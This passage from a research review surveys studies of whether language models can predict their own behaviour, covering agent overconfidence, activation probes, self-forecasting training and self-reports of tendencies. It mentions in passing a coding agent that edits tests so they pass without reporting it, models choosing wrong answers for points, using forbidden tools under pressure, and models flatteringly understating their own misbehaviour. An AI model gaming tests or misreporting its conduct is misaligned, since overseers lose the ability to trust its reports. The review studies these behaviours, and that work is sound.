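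All ten models were overconfident. As they learned about the task, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating successes from failures. Then their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and the estimates became less informative than at the start. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

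In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, and told it the result of each one it attempted. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%. However, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests that their stated confidence, though too high, reflects something that affects their behaviour.

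*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in newer models on 100 harder tasks. Asked to judge finished work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time when the true rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% against 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. But confidence fell during the tasks, with Claude's average estimate dropping from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The fall was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so it could not be used as a sign of coming failure.

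The two studies differ in their tasks, their models, and the source of the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues told a second copy of the model to review the work so far and look for signs of confusion. Whether an agent's confidence rises or falls may therefore depend as much on how researchers ask for the estimate as on the model's self-knowledge.

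Neither study shows whether a model can predict what it will pursue. An agent could know that it will edit the tests if its repairs fail, yet be far too confident that the repairs will work. It could also give well-calibrated estimates of its success based on how hard the task looks, without being able to predict its own aims. If our coding agent predicts that the tests will pass and then makes them pass by changing the expected results, its forecast is accurate but omits the change to the tests, which is what the developer most needed to know.

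### What a model encodes before it answers

A model can't write a whole answer in one pass, but one pass may already determine some features of the answer. Researchers look for these features with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on a model's activations from just before the first word of its answer. The probes could predict, better than chance, how long the answer would be, how many steps a solution would take, which option the model would choose after an explanation, and which animal it would put in a story. The probes also worked on prompts from other datasets, though less well. The story task was a limited test because the model had to add only one sentence. Still, the activations before the first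 word seem to contain more information about the rest of the answer than one would expect if the model worked out its answer only step by step.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. Models without instruction training gave estimates almost unrelated to the actual length, and most of the others did only slightly better. The probes predicted length far better than either group. This is the most encouraging result in the section for self-prediction training, because it suggests that the model already has some of the information and lacks only the ability to report it, which fine-tuning might supply.

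The same may be true of actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models on two benchmarks where the models had to decide whether to use a tool. Probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks before the models had written any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while an unrelated push of similar size reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after the push it wrote reasoning for using the tool and set the volume to 100.

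But a probe can succeed without detecting a plan. Whether a request needs a tool is often obvious from the request, so the activations may only record that the tool fits. The pushing experiments show that these activations affect the decision, but not that the decision is final. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to act or abstain, and compared probes with a predictor that saw only the text. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the 0.63 from text alone. Their AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. The decision in that model seems to form late, so a report made at the start could not have revealed it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that a probe placed just before the model mentions a possible answer may only detect the word that is about to appear.

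Signs of eventual success may also appear early. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found them within the first few words of reasoning. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that internal activations predicted success better than features of the text did for agents using a command line, a database or Python.

### Training agents to forecast their own runs

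In 2026, several groups trained agents on tasks close to predicting their own future behaviour, mostly to make them act better. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, trained agents to list their upcoming actions, using labels from the agents' own successful runs. On simulated science experiments, this raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 64.5% to 72.5%. Forecasting the current action and the next two worked best. Forecasting four steps ahead worked slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the growing influence of observations the agent has not yet seen. The case against long-range prediction is based on the same problem, which appeared here within a few steps.

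The training teaches the agent to predict only what it does when things go well, because the labels come only from successful runs. A developer asking about cheating cares at least as much about what the agent does when repairs keep failing. Yu and colleagues couldn't just add the failed runs, because the forecaster and the agent share the same weights. Practice at forecasting bad actions also taught the agent to take them, and its reward fell to zero early in training. Training on successful runs caused a different problem. Many of the successful airline customer-service runs consisted of refusing a request. After the training, the agent also refused customers it should have helped, and its success rate on airline tasks fell from 26.2% to 16.2%.

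*Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains agents to write a rough outline of what lies ahead before each action. According to *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), another model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote the training outlines using records of complete runs. Such an outline is closer to a plan than a prediction, because the agent reads it before acting and may make it come true by following it.

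*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) comes closest to training a model to predict its own behaviour over a whole run. The researchers placed models in simulated conversations, some with tools, designed to bring out 20 kinds of behaviour, such as self-preservation. They then changed something partway through, reran the conversation from that point, and had another model score the result from 1 to 10. The original model had to predict this score without seeing the full run. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate answers instead of supplying answers to copy.

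Zeng and colleagues mainly tested whether this training improved answers to a different set of questions, about single replies, such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. It helped GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B but made Qwen3-8B worse. Training directly on questions about single replies improved all three. But when models trained on such questions predicted each other, a model had no consistent advantage in predicting itself. For example, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

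Yu and colleagues judged forecasts by whether they improved the agent, and Zeng and colleagues looked mainly at transfer to single replies. Little work has measured how accurately a trained agent can predict what it will do over a whole task on projects it has never seen.

### Letting the model reason first

In most of these experiments, the model can't reason in writing before it predicts, but a developer has no reason to impose that restriction. Written reasoning lets the model record an intermediate result and continue from there, so it isn't limited to what it can compute in a single pass. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found that reasoning had a large effect on a related skill, recognising that one's own information may be out of date. In the study's text game, objects move between containers while characters enter and leave a room, so a player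 who was outside may have missed a move. Even the leading models recognised this no more often than chance without reasoning, but several did as well as people when they could reason first. The game doesn't test whether models can predict their own behaviour, though.

Reasoning has helped less with predictions of behaviour. Zeng and colleagues found that it improved some families of models and hurt others. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict whether an extra instruction would change how it wrote a short function to find the largest number in a list. The instruction was to introduce variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. Claude reasoned that it would still use Python's built-in `max` and add the variables as dummies, so it would not need a loop. When it wrote the function, it used a loop in all five attempts.

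The reasoning was sensible, and it described what a sensible programmer might do. Claude could have got the right answer by writing out the function and checking for a loop, but that would have been running the scenario rather than predicting the result. Similarly, a model that drafts the film review before predicting its verdict only has to read the draft. The prediction will usually be right, apart from chance differences between drafts, but it takes as much computation as the answer and doesn't show that the model knew the verdict beforehand.

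A model can also predict its behaviour by reasoning about the points on which that behaviour depends, which takes more work than a snap answer but less than a full draft. The coding agent might note that the specification contradicts a test, that honest repairs will therefore fail, and that it would then have to choose between reporting the problem and editing the test file. This takes much less computation than an hour of work on the project, and the agent does not have to invent every error message, as it would if it imagined the whole scenario. But it still has to predict which option it would choose. When developers have a realistic copy of the project, they can let the agent work on it and check whether it edited the test file. Forecasts matter most when there is no such copy, or when there are too many possible projects to try, and the agent then has to rely on what it knows about its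 own habits.

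## Predicting one's own tendencies across many situations

A coding agent that can't predict what it will do on a particular project might still be able to report that it edits the tests on about one project in ten. To do so, it would need a usable summary of how it tends to behave, but it wouldn't have to simulate any run from start to finish. Such a summary would be most useful to developers in situations they haven't tested. Blandfort and Pawar ran the most direct test so far of whether language models have such a summary and whether training can give them one.

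### Asking models about their habits before any training

The study used nine evaluations. Some consist of short exchanges and measure, for example, how often a model treats loan or job applicants differently by age, sex or race, gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees, or picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Others give the model tools and a longer task. In PropensityBench, the model comes under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. In τ²-bench, it works for an airline while a customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. The study tested nine models, three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries.

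For each condition $i$ of an evaluation, such as one school subject in the sycophancy test, the researchers measured the model's rate $y_i$ and asked for a prediction $\hat{y}_i$. They then computed the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The overall level of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a model that predicted half its actual rate in every condition would still score 1. A model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored 0.

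| Basis of the prediction | Average $r$ |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about "you" | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The same rates, read by a different model (Claude Sonnet 4) | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions, question about "you" | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions, question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
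| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

When given only a description, the models could barely predict where they were more likely to misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in to a disagreeing user 0% of the time in every subject. Predictions improved when the models saw the exact questions, but the typical correlation between predicted and actual behavior was still less than a third of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. On the tasks with tools, the exact material covered only the opening situation, so low scores there may be partly due to the difficulty of predicting a long interaction.

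### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" did not lower the score. With the exact questions in view, the general version scored +0.28 and the personal version +0.24. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (personal minus general) ran from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage from asking a model about itself would be small.

The average of other models' predictions about themselves did even better, at +0.35, but averaging cancels some of the errors in individual predictions, which makes the comparison less informative. A cleaner test compares one model's predictions with the behaviour of each model in turn. These predictions correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the others, so they described that model hardly any better than they described other AI assistants.

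Models did not predict better from their own records either. Blandfort and Pawar had six models read their own and one another's measured rates and predict the missing ones. The predictions were about as accurate when a model read another model's record (+0.25) as when it read its own (+0.24), so the useful information was in the record, where other models could use it too.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing personal to know. To check, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour the other models' behaviour leaves unexplained:

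$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise. The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, since models find the same subjects hard. On the airline tasks it was about 0.97. There was plenty to know there, yet the models' self-reports scored +0.01, or +0.11 when they saw the opening material. That evaluation had only seven test conditions, so both figures are rough.

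There were faint signs that the predictions reflected something specific to the model making them. Predictions made from the exact questions had a partial correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour, controlling for the other models' average behaviour. This was mostly because of the discrimination and sycophancy tests. In preliminary data, models that saw exam questions and predicted another named model's scores gave predictions that fitted their own scores better than the named model's (+0.28 against +0.21). They may have worked through the questions themselves and reported the result, regardless of which model they were asked about. That resembles self-simulation, and it would help only when the exact questions are available.

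### The flattering bias

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was on the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when models could see the exact questions. In the sycophancy test, for example, self-reports were 8 points below the true rate, while their answers about AI agents in general were 5 points above it. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, models rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general.

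A lower estimate can be more accurate. On the test where wrong answers earn extra points, models' reports about themselves were only 2 points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. But across all nine evaluations, self-reports were 19 points too low on average, and on PropensityBench they were 42 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two framings after seeing the test results, so this comparison is less reliable than the findings they had specified in advance.

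The individual answers suggest that the bias arises because models state a policy when asked about themselves. Asked "would you", they often answered "I would not" and gave exactly 0%. When asked about a typical assistant facing the same question, the same models tended to estimate a frequency, sometimes reasoning that such assistants defer to confident users. In 27% of matched pairs, the model gave 0% for itself and a higher number for assistants in general, while the reverse happened in only 3%. The bias was larger when the questions were more explicit. When the prompt described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%.

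Some of the models' answers are suppressed, but there is little sign that the models know their true rates and conceal them. The researchers tested for hidden knowledge with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones, and found none. On PropensityBench, casual slang with a reassurance that models do this all the time ended one model's flat denial and raised its correlation to about +0.47, but the same wording failed with the others.

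The study did not detect an advantage for stronger models. On four evaluations with short exchanges, the self-reports of the three frontier models (as of mid-2026) scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

### Three sets of training data

Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own habits, so poor results before special training don't show that a model can't learn to do it. Blandfort and Pawar therefore fine-tuned models on three kinds of examples, all with labels from the model's own measured behaviour:

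- *Rates.* The prompt shows several yes-or-no questions of one kind, without naming the kind, and asks in how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer yes. The desired answer is the measured number, such as 83.
- *Deviations from other models.* The questions are of the same sort, but the model has to say how many more or fewer times it would answer yes than a typical model. An answer of −17 means 17 fewer.
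- *Properties of single answers.* The prompt shows one question and asks, for example, what the second word of the model's reply would be. These 30,000 examples follow Binder and colleagues' method.

The deviations address a weakness of the plain rates. If a typical model says yes to 80 questions out of 100 and this one says yes to 83, it can get very close to its label of 83 by describing a typical assistant. General knowledge of assistants doesn't help it predict a label of +3, its difference from the typical model.

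### Better predictions of answers, no better knowledge of tendencies

The third set of examples gives the clearest result on transfer. The researchers trained four models to predict properties of individual answers, tested them on similar new questions, and then asked the models about their tendencies in the behavioural evaluations.

| Model | Single answers predicted correctly | Self-report of tendencies ($r$) | The same with exact questions ($r$) |
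|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43% on the single answers, so the training worked as intended, as it had in the original experiments. But it barely changed how accurately the models reported their tendencies. Llama's accuracy on single answers rose by 28 percentage points, while the correlation for its tendencies rose by 0.01. Qwen's correlation rose the most, by 0.07, and Gemma's fell slightly.

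DeepSeek, which had not been trained to predict itself, could also predict single answers without being able to report its tendencies. It predicted 62.2% of its single answers correctly, far above the 38.4% from guessing, but its reports of its own tendencies were close to useless. This suggests that skill at predicting answers does not bring knowledge of tendencies with it. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the two abilities differ in what a single pass through the network represents.

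The averages can't be compared directly with the +0.04 in the earlier table, which covered nine evaluations and twelve entries. DeepSeek's averages, for example, cover only three evaluations, so few that an improvement on one behaviour could cancel a decline on another. But four models from different developers gave similar results, which makes it unlikely that a large general benefit went unnoticed.

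### The moving target

Training on rates taught the models something about rates. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by measuring how much the word "yes" sways a model. Suppose that in some questions about wanting more power, answering yes means wanting it, and in others answering no does. A model that favours power 70% of the time on the first kind and 50% on the second has a gap of 20 percentage points. They chose this gap because it varies from model to model much more than the overall rates do, so a model can't predict it well from a general picture of AI assistants.

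Fine-tuning, however, changes the model whose behaviour supplied the labels. Training the original model, $M_0$, to report its own behaviour turns it into a new model, $M_1$. A true self-report from $M_1$ must describe the behaviour of $M_1$, which nobody had measured when the researchers wrote the labels. They could measure it and retrain $M_0$ on new labels, but this would produce yet another model. The process ends only at a fixed point, a model that behaves exactly as its own training labels say.

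The table shows the results of one round on 40 groups of questions left out of training. The first column of figures gives the average size of the change in the gap, in percentage points. The other three give correlations between predicted and measured gaps.

| Model | Change in behaviour (points) | Original model's predictions and its own behaviour | Trained model's predictions and the original behaviour | Trained model's predictions and its own new behaviour |
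|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | +0.463 | +0.736 | +0.934 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.7 | +0.762 | +0.949 | +0.851 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.1 | +0.761 | +0.942 | +0.949 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.2 | −0.173 | +0.713 | +0.719 |

Gemma's gaps changed by about 5 percentage points, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour equally well, so it had almost reached a fixed point in one round. Qwen's gaps changed by nearly 12 points, and its predictions fitted its original behaviour (+0.949) better than its new behaviour (+0.851). Checking Qwen's predictions only against its training labels would therefore have overestimated its self-knowledge.

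Llama changed most, by about 27 points, but its reported results seem inconsistent. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but according to their column headings, its predictions fit the new behaviour (+0.934) better than the old (+0.736). The two figures may have been swapped. According to a footnote, noisy measurements lowered the figure for new behaviour, which would be odd for a correlation as high as 0.934. Either way, the two figures differ by 0.198 for Llama, 0.098 for Qwen and under 0.01 for the other two models, so the difference grows with the change in behaviour.

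Developers can account for changes in the model's behaviour during training by measuring the trained model again. But once they have measured a behaviour, they no longer need the model's report of it. The training would be useful only if it improved reports about behaviours nobody had measured.

### Gains that need a correction

The clearest candidate for such an improvement was DiscrimEval, the evaluation with loan and job applicants. Before training, Gemma's self-report of how its decisions varied with the applicant did not correlate with its behaviour. The correlation was +0.41 after training on rates and +0.64 after training on deviations. The training data contained no DiscrimEval questions.

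An increase like this can occur without any new self-knowledge. Suppose that a model has a general picture of how AI assistants treat applicants and repeats it as a description of itself. If fine-tuning happens to make the model behave more like other assistants, the same description becomes more accurate, although the model has learned nothing about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore checked how well the average behaviour of other models predicted the model before and after training, and subtracted the improvement:

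$$\text{self-specific gain} = \Delta r_{\text{self-report}} - \Delta r_{\text{other models}}.$$

For Gemma trained on rates, the corrected gain is 0.408 − 0.119 = 0.289, so most of the gain remains. With training on deviations, the corrected gain is 0.403. Llama trained on single answers also reported its behaviour on DiscrimEval better after training, but the correction removed almost all of that gain.

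All four models trained on rates had a positive corrected gain, but the other three results are much weaker than Gemma's. Llama's gain was 0.092 and Qwen's was 0.065, but the researchers drop these models' DiscrimEval results elsewhere in the same appendix because the measured behaviour was too unreliable to score. DeepSeek's gain was 0.135, but its self-report had improved by only 0.040. The rest came from other models predicting it less accurately, which means its behaviour had become less typical. When DeepSeek trained on deviations, its corrected gain on DiscrimEval was slightly negative, and it improved on sycophancy instead.

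On PropensityBench, the training produced large changes in both directions. When the models saw the exact material, training on rates raised the correlation for Gemma's predictions from +0.12 to +0.72, but lowered Llama's from +0.51 to −0.13 and Qwen's from +0.68 to +0.42. Oddly, it also raised the correlation for Llama's answers to the plain question, without the exact material, from 0 to +0.35. Correlations over a few dozen conditions vary a good deal by chance, and these are among the most extreme results in a table with dozens of entries. Gemma's rise may be real, particularly as training on deviations also raised its correlation, though only to +0.44. But a developer couldn't have known beforehand that the method would improve Gemma's predictions and worsen Llama's.

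The experiments leave room for better training. The researchers ran only one round of training and tested the trained models on at most four of the nine evaluations. They did not test them on the airline tasks, which run for up to 40 steps and on which models differ most. The training on rates used only yes-or-no questions about opinions and behaviour. DiscrimEval also asks for yes-or-no decisions, which may be why some of the learning carried over to it. Nobody has yet trained a model on measured rates for a wide range of actions, repeated the process until its behaviour settled, and then tested it on kinds of action that were absent from training.

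### When stated preferences match later choices

A separate line of research asks models that haven't been trained to predict themselves what they prefer, then checks whether they act on it. The results are more mixed, though one study found very close agreement. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and used the choices to work out how each model ranked them. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

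The agreement weakened as the behaviour became less like the original question. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a given recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no effect. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. They found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. Models' training to be helpful may outweigh these preferences when there is a task to complete.

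Even the closest agreement between a model's stated preferences and its advice doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are both choices between two names, and the same learned associations could produce both answers. The study also didn't test whether one model's stated preferences predicted another model's advice equally well. Most of the apparent self-knowledge in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations disappeared under that comparison. A developer who only wants to know what advice a model will give can still use its stated preferences.

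Asking a model about its behaviour first can also create the agreement between its answer and what it then does. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions, such as playing a card game carefully, and then observed their behaviour, using 54 combinations of settings and prompts per model. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions and behaviour correlated at +0.40 on average over three tasks, about as well as they do in people. When they were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a reliable positive correlation.

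For sycophancy, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from +0.47 in the same conversation to −0.07 in separate conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly stable between the two arrangements, but their sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other, so the questionnaire had evidently influenced what they did next. In the honesty task, which tested how models stated and revised their confidence, most of the correlation survived (+0.67 to +0.53), so some dispositions may be stable enough to report. On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was stable but negative (−0.66 in separate conversations), meaning that stronger reported intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers.

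Comparisons between models have been less encouraging. Standard personality questionnaires may ask about traits that language models don't have, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new questions about habits such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models answered consistently, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but even that estimate was compatible with zero. It was −0.14 for caution, the trait on which human raters agreed most. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

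In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tied the questions more closely to the behaviour by turning each questionnaire statement into realistic requests for advice. People checked that the possible actions supported or opposed the statement. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in dilemmas where people were divided. A position on a seven-point scale doesn't translate into an exact rate of impulsive advice, so this mismatch alone could come from comparing two different scales. But self-reports also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others, which the difference in scales can't explain.

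How closely a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. In Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues' *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models compared values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, then chose between actions in dilemmas, which gave two rankings of each model's values. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences remained in the ranking. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices follow that ranking.

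This suggests that some of the mismatch comes from forcing models to state preferences they don't firmly have, but that doesn't explain all of it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the last round of economic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

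A further difficulty is that a model's stated reason for refusing may not be its real one. In the donation study's reading test, one model was more likely to refuse on the grounds that answering would be cheating when a correct answer would benefit a recipient it ranked low. The user's request was the same whoever received the money, and Slama and colleagues conclude that the model's preference was probably the underlying reason.

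## Reporting the weights behind a decision

Researchers rarely know the true reason for a model's decision, so they can't score the reason it gives. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models known decision weights and then asking the models to report them. Their study is the strongest evidence so far that models can be trained to report something about what produces their outputs.

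### Planting the weights and recovering them

The researchers made up 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The options differed on five numerical attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

Here is an example with three invented weights. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area, 90 for ceiling height and 20 for quiet. Each attribute runs from 0 for the lowest possible value to 1 for the highest. Condo A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three attributes, and condo B scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Their totals are

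$$A: \; (-40)(0.9) + (90)(0.3) + (20)(0.5) = 1$$

$$B: \; (-40)(0.4) + (90)(0.6) + (20)(0.2) = 42$$

so Macbeth chooses B, the smaller condo with the higher ceilings. The model's training example contains the two descriptions and the letter B, but none of the weights. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character and fitted the logistic regression described earlier, which estimates the weights from the choices. Macbeth's choice of B could mean that he likes high ceilings or that he dislikes large floors, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. Over many choices, some pairs of condos differ mainly in ceiling height and others mainly in floor area, so fewer sets of weights fit all the choices. The overall scale of the weights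 is harder to determine, because doubling every weight would leave every winner the same. The researchers therefore compared sets of weights by correlation, which is unaffected by scale. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the models again saw two options, but had to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, instead of choosing an option. The researchers averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the recovered weights. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from them.

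The models also couldn't have used common sense to work out the weights, because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to be given a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. The models might have kept some of their original, sensible preferences through the fine-tuning, and they could have guessed those. To check, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models used.

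### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the reports of models that had no practice at reporting. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The third experiment tested reports of *native* weights, which a model uses without anyone having planted them. The models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and the researchers estimated the weights from 100 choices per character. The researchers then compared the models' reports from before and after training on all 100 original characters.

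| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after report training on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

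The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports of planted weights accounted for about 29% of the variation before report training and 55% after. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights, which is equivalent to about 64% of the variation.

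The second experiment used the planted weights as labels, rather than the weights recovered from the model's choices. The researchers deliberately departed from ordinary self-prediction training in this way. Any differences between the two sets of weights probably came from the model's common-sense preferences, and the researchers didn't want the training to succeed by teaching models to report those preferences.

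### How far the training transferred

The improvement on native weights is transfer, because none of the training examples reported a native weight and the new characters made new kinds of decisions. By contrast, practice at predicting second characters did not improve GPT-4o's predictions of its own sycophancy. But the native-weight test closely resembled the training. It used the same prompt wording and answer format, and the task was still to weigh five listed attributes of two options. Plunkett and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the training extends to any other kind of internal process.

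The weights also belong to characters that the model plays. When GPT-4o reports a weight of 90 for ceiling height, it is describing Macbeth as a condo buyer, much as a novelist might describe a character's tastes. No one asked the model how much each factor counts when it acts as itself, which is what a developer wants to know.

With native weights, guessing could again explain accurate reports. Most people want their cereal cheap and nutritious, so a model that chooses the same way can report its weights correctly by describing most people. Blandfort and Pawar found that self-reports of tendencies mostly fitted AI assistants in general, and reports of native weights could be similarly generic. Plunkett and colleagues didn't run the usual test, which is to train a second model on the same reports and ask it for GPT-4o's native weights. Even without more training, comparing GPT-4o-mini's reports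 with GPT-4o's choices would show how much of the 0.71 depends on which model is reporting.

Newer models with no report training also give only a partial account of their native weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four model families choose between drugs, policies or software packages with four attributes each. A regression fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80% of new ones. For each new choice, the researchers multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. They took the attribute that most favoured the predicted option to be the one driving the choice. The models named that attribute as most important 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the regression, which can easily rank two attributes of nearly equal influence in the wrong order.

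The match was also 61% when the same models, in a fresh conversation, rated how decisive each attribute was without choosing. The models were therefore no more accurate when they named a reason along with their choice than when they judged the two options from scratch. This fits the idea that a model asked for its reason gives a sensible assessment of the options, which is often right because its choices are sensible too.

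### Learning to use the scale

Report training might also have taught the models how to answer the question. "How heavily" an attribute counts suggests a size, but an answer on a scale from −100 to 100 also needs a sign. A model that strongly prefers quiet refrigerators might give noise a weight of 80, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80.

If a model reported the size of every planted weight correctly but always left out the minus sign, its reports would have a correlation of about zero with the true weights, because positive and negative weights were equally common. Learning to include the minus signs could greatly improve its reports without teaching it anything new about itself. The improvement would carry over to native weights, because they use the same scale.

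Learning the format can't explain the first experiment, in which the models got 0.54 and 0.50 with no practice, but it could explain an unknown part of the later gains. The researchers could have measured that part by training another copy to turn written descriptions of a character's tastes into numbers on the same scale. That copy would learn the format but get no practice at reporting what it had learned from choices.

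### Whether the report depends on the weight

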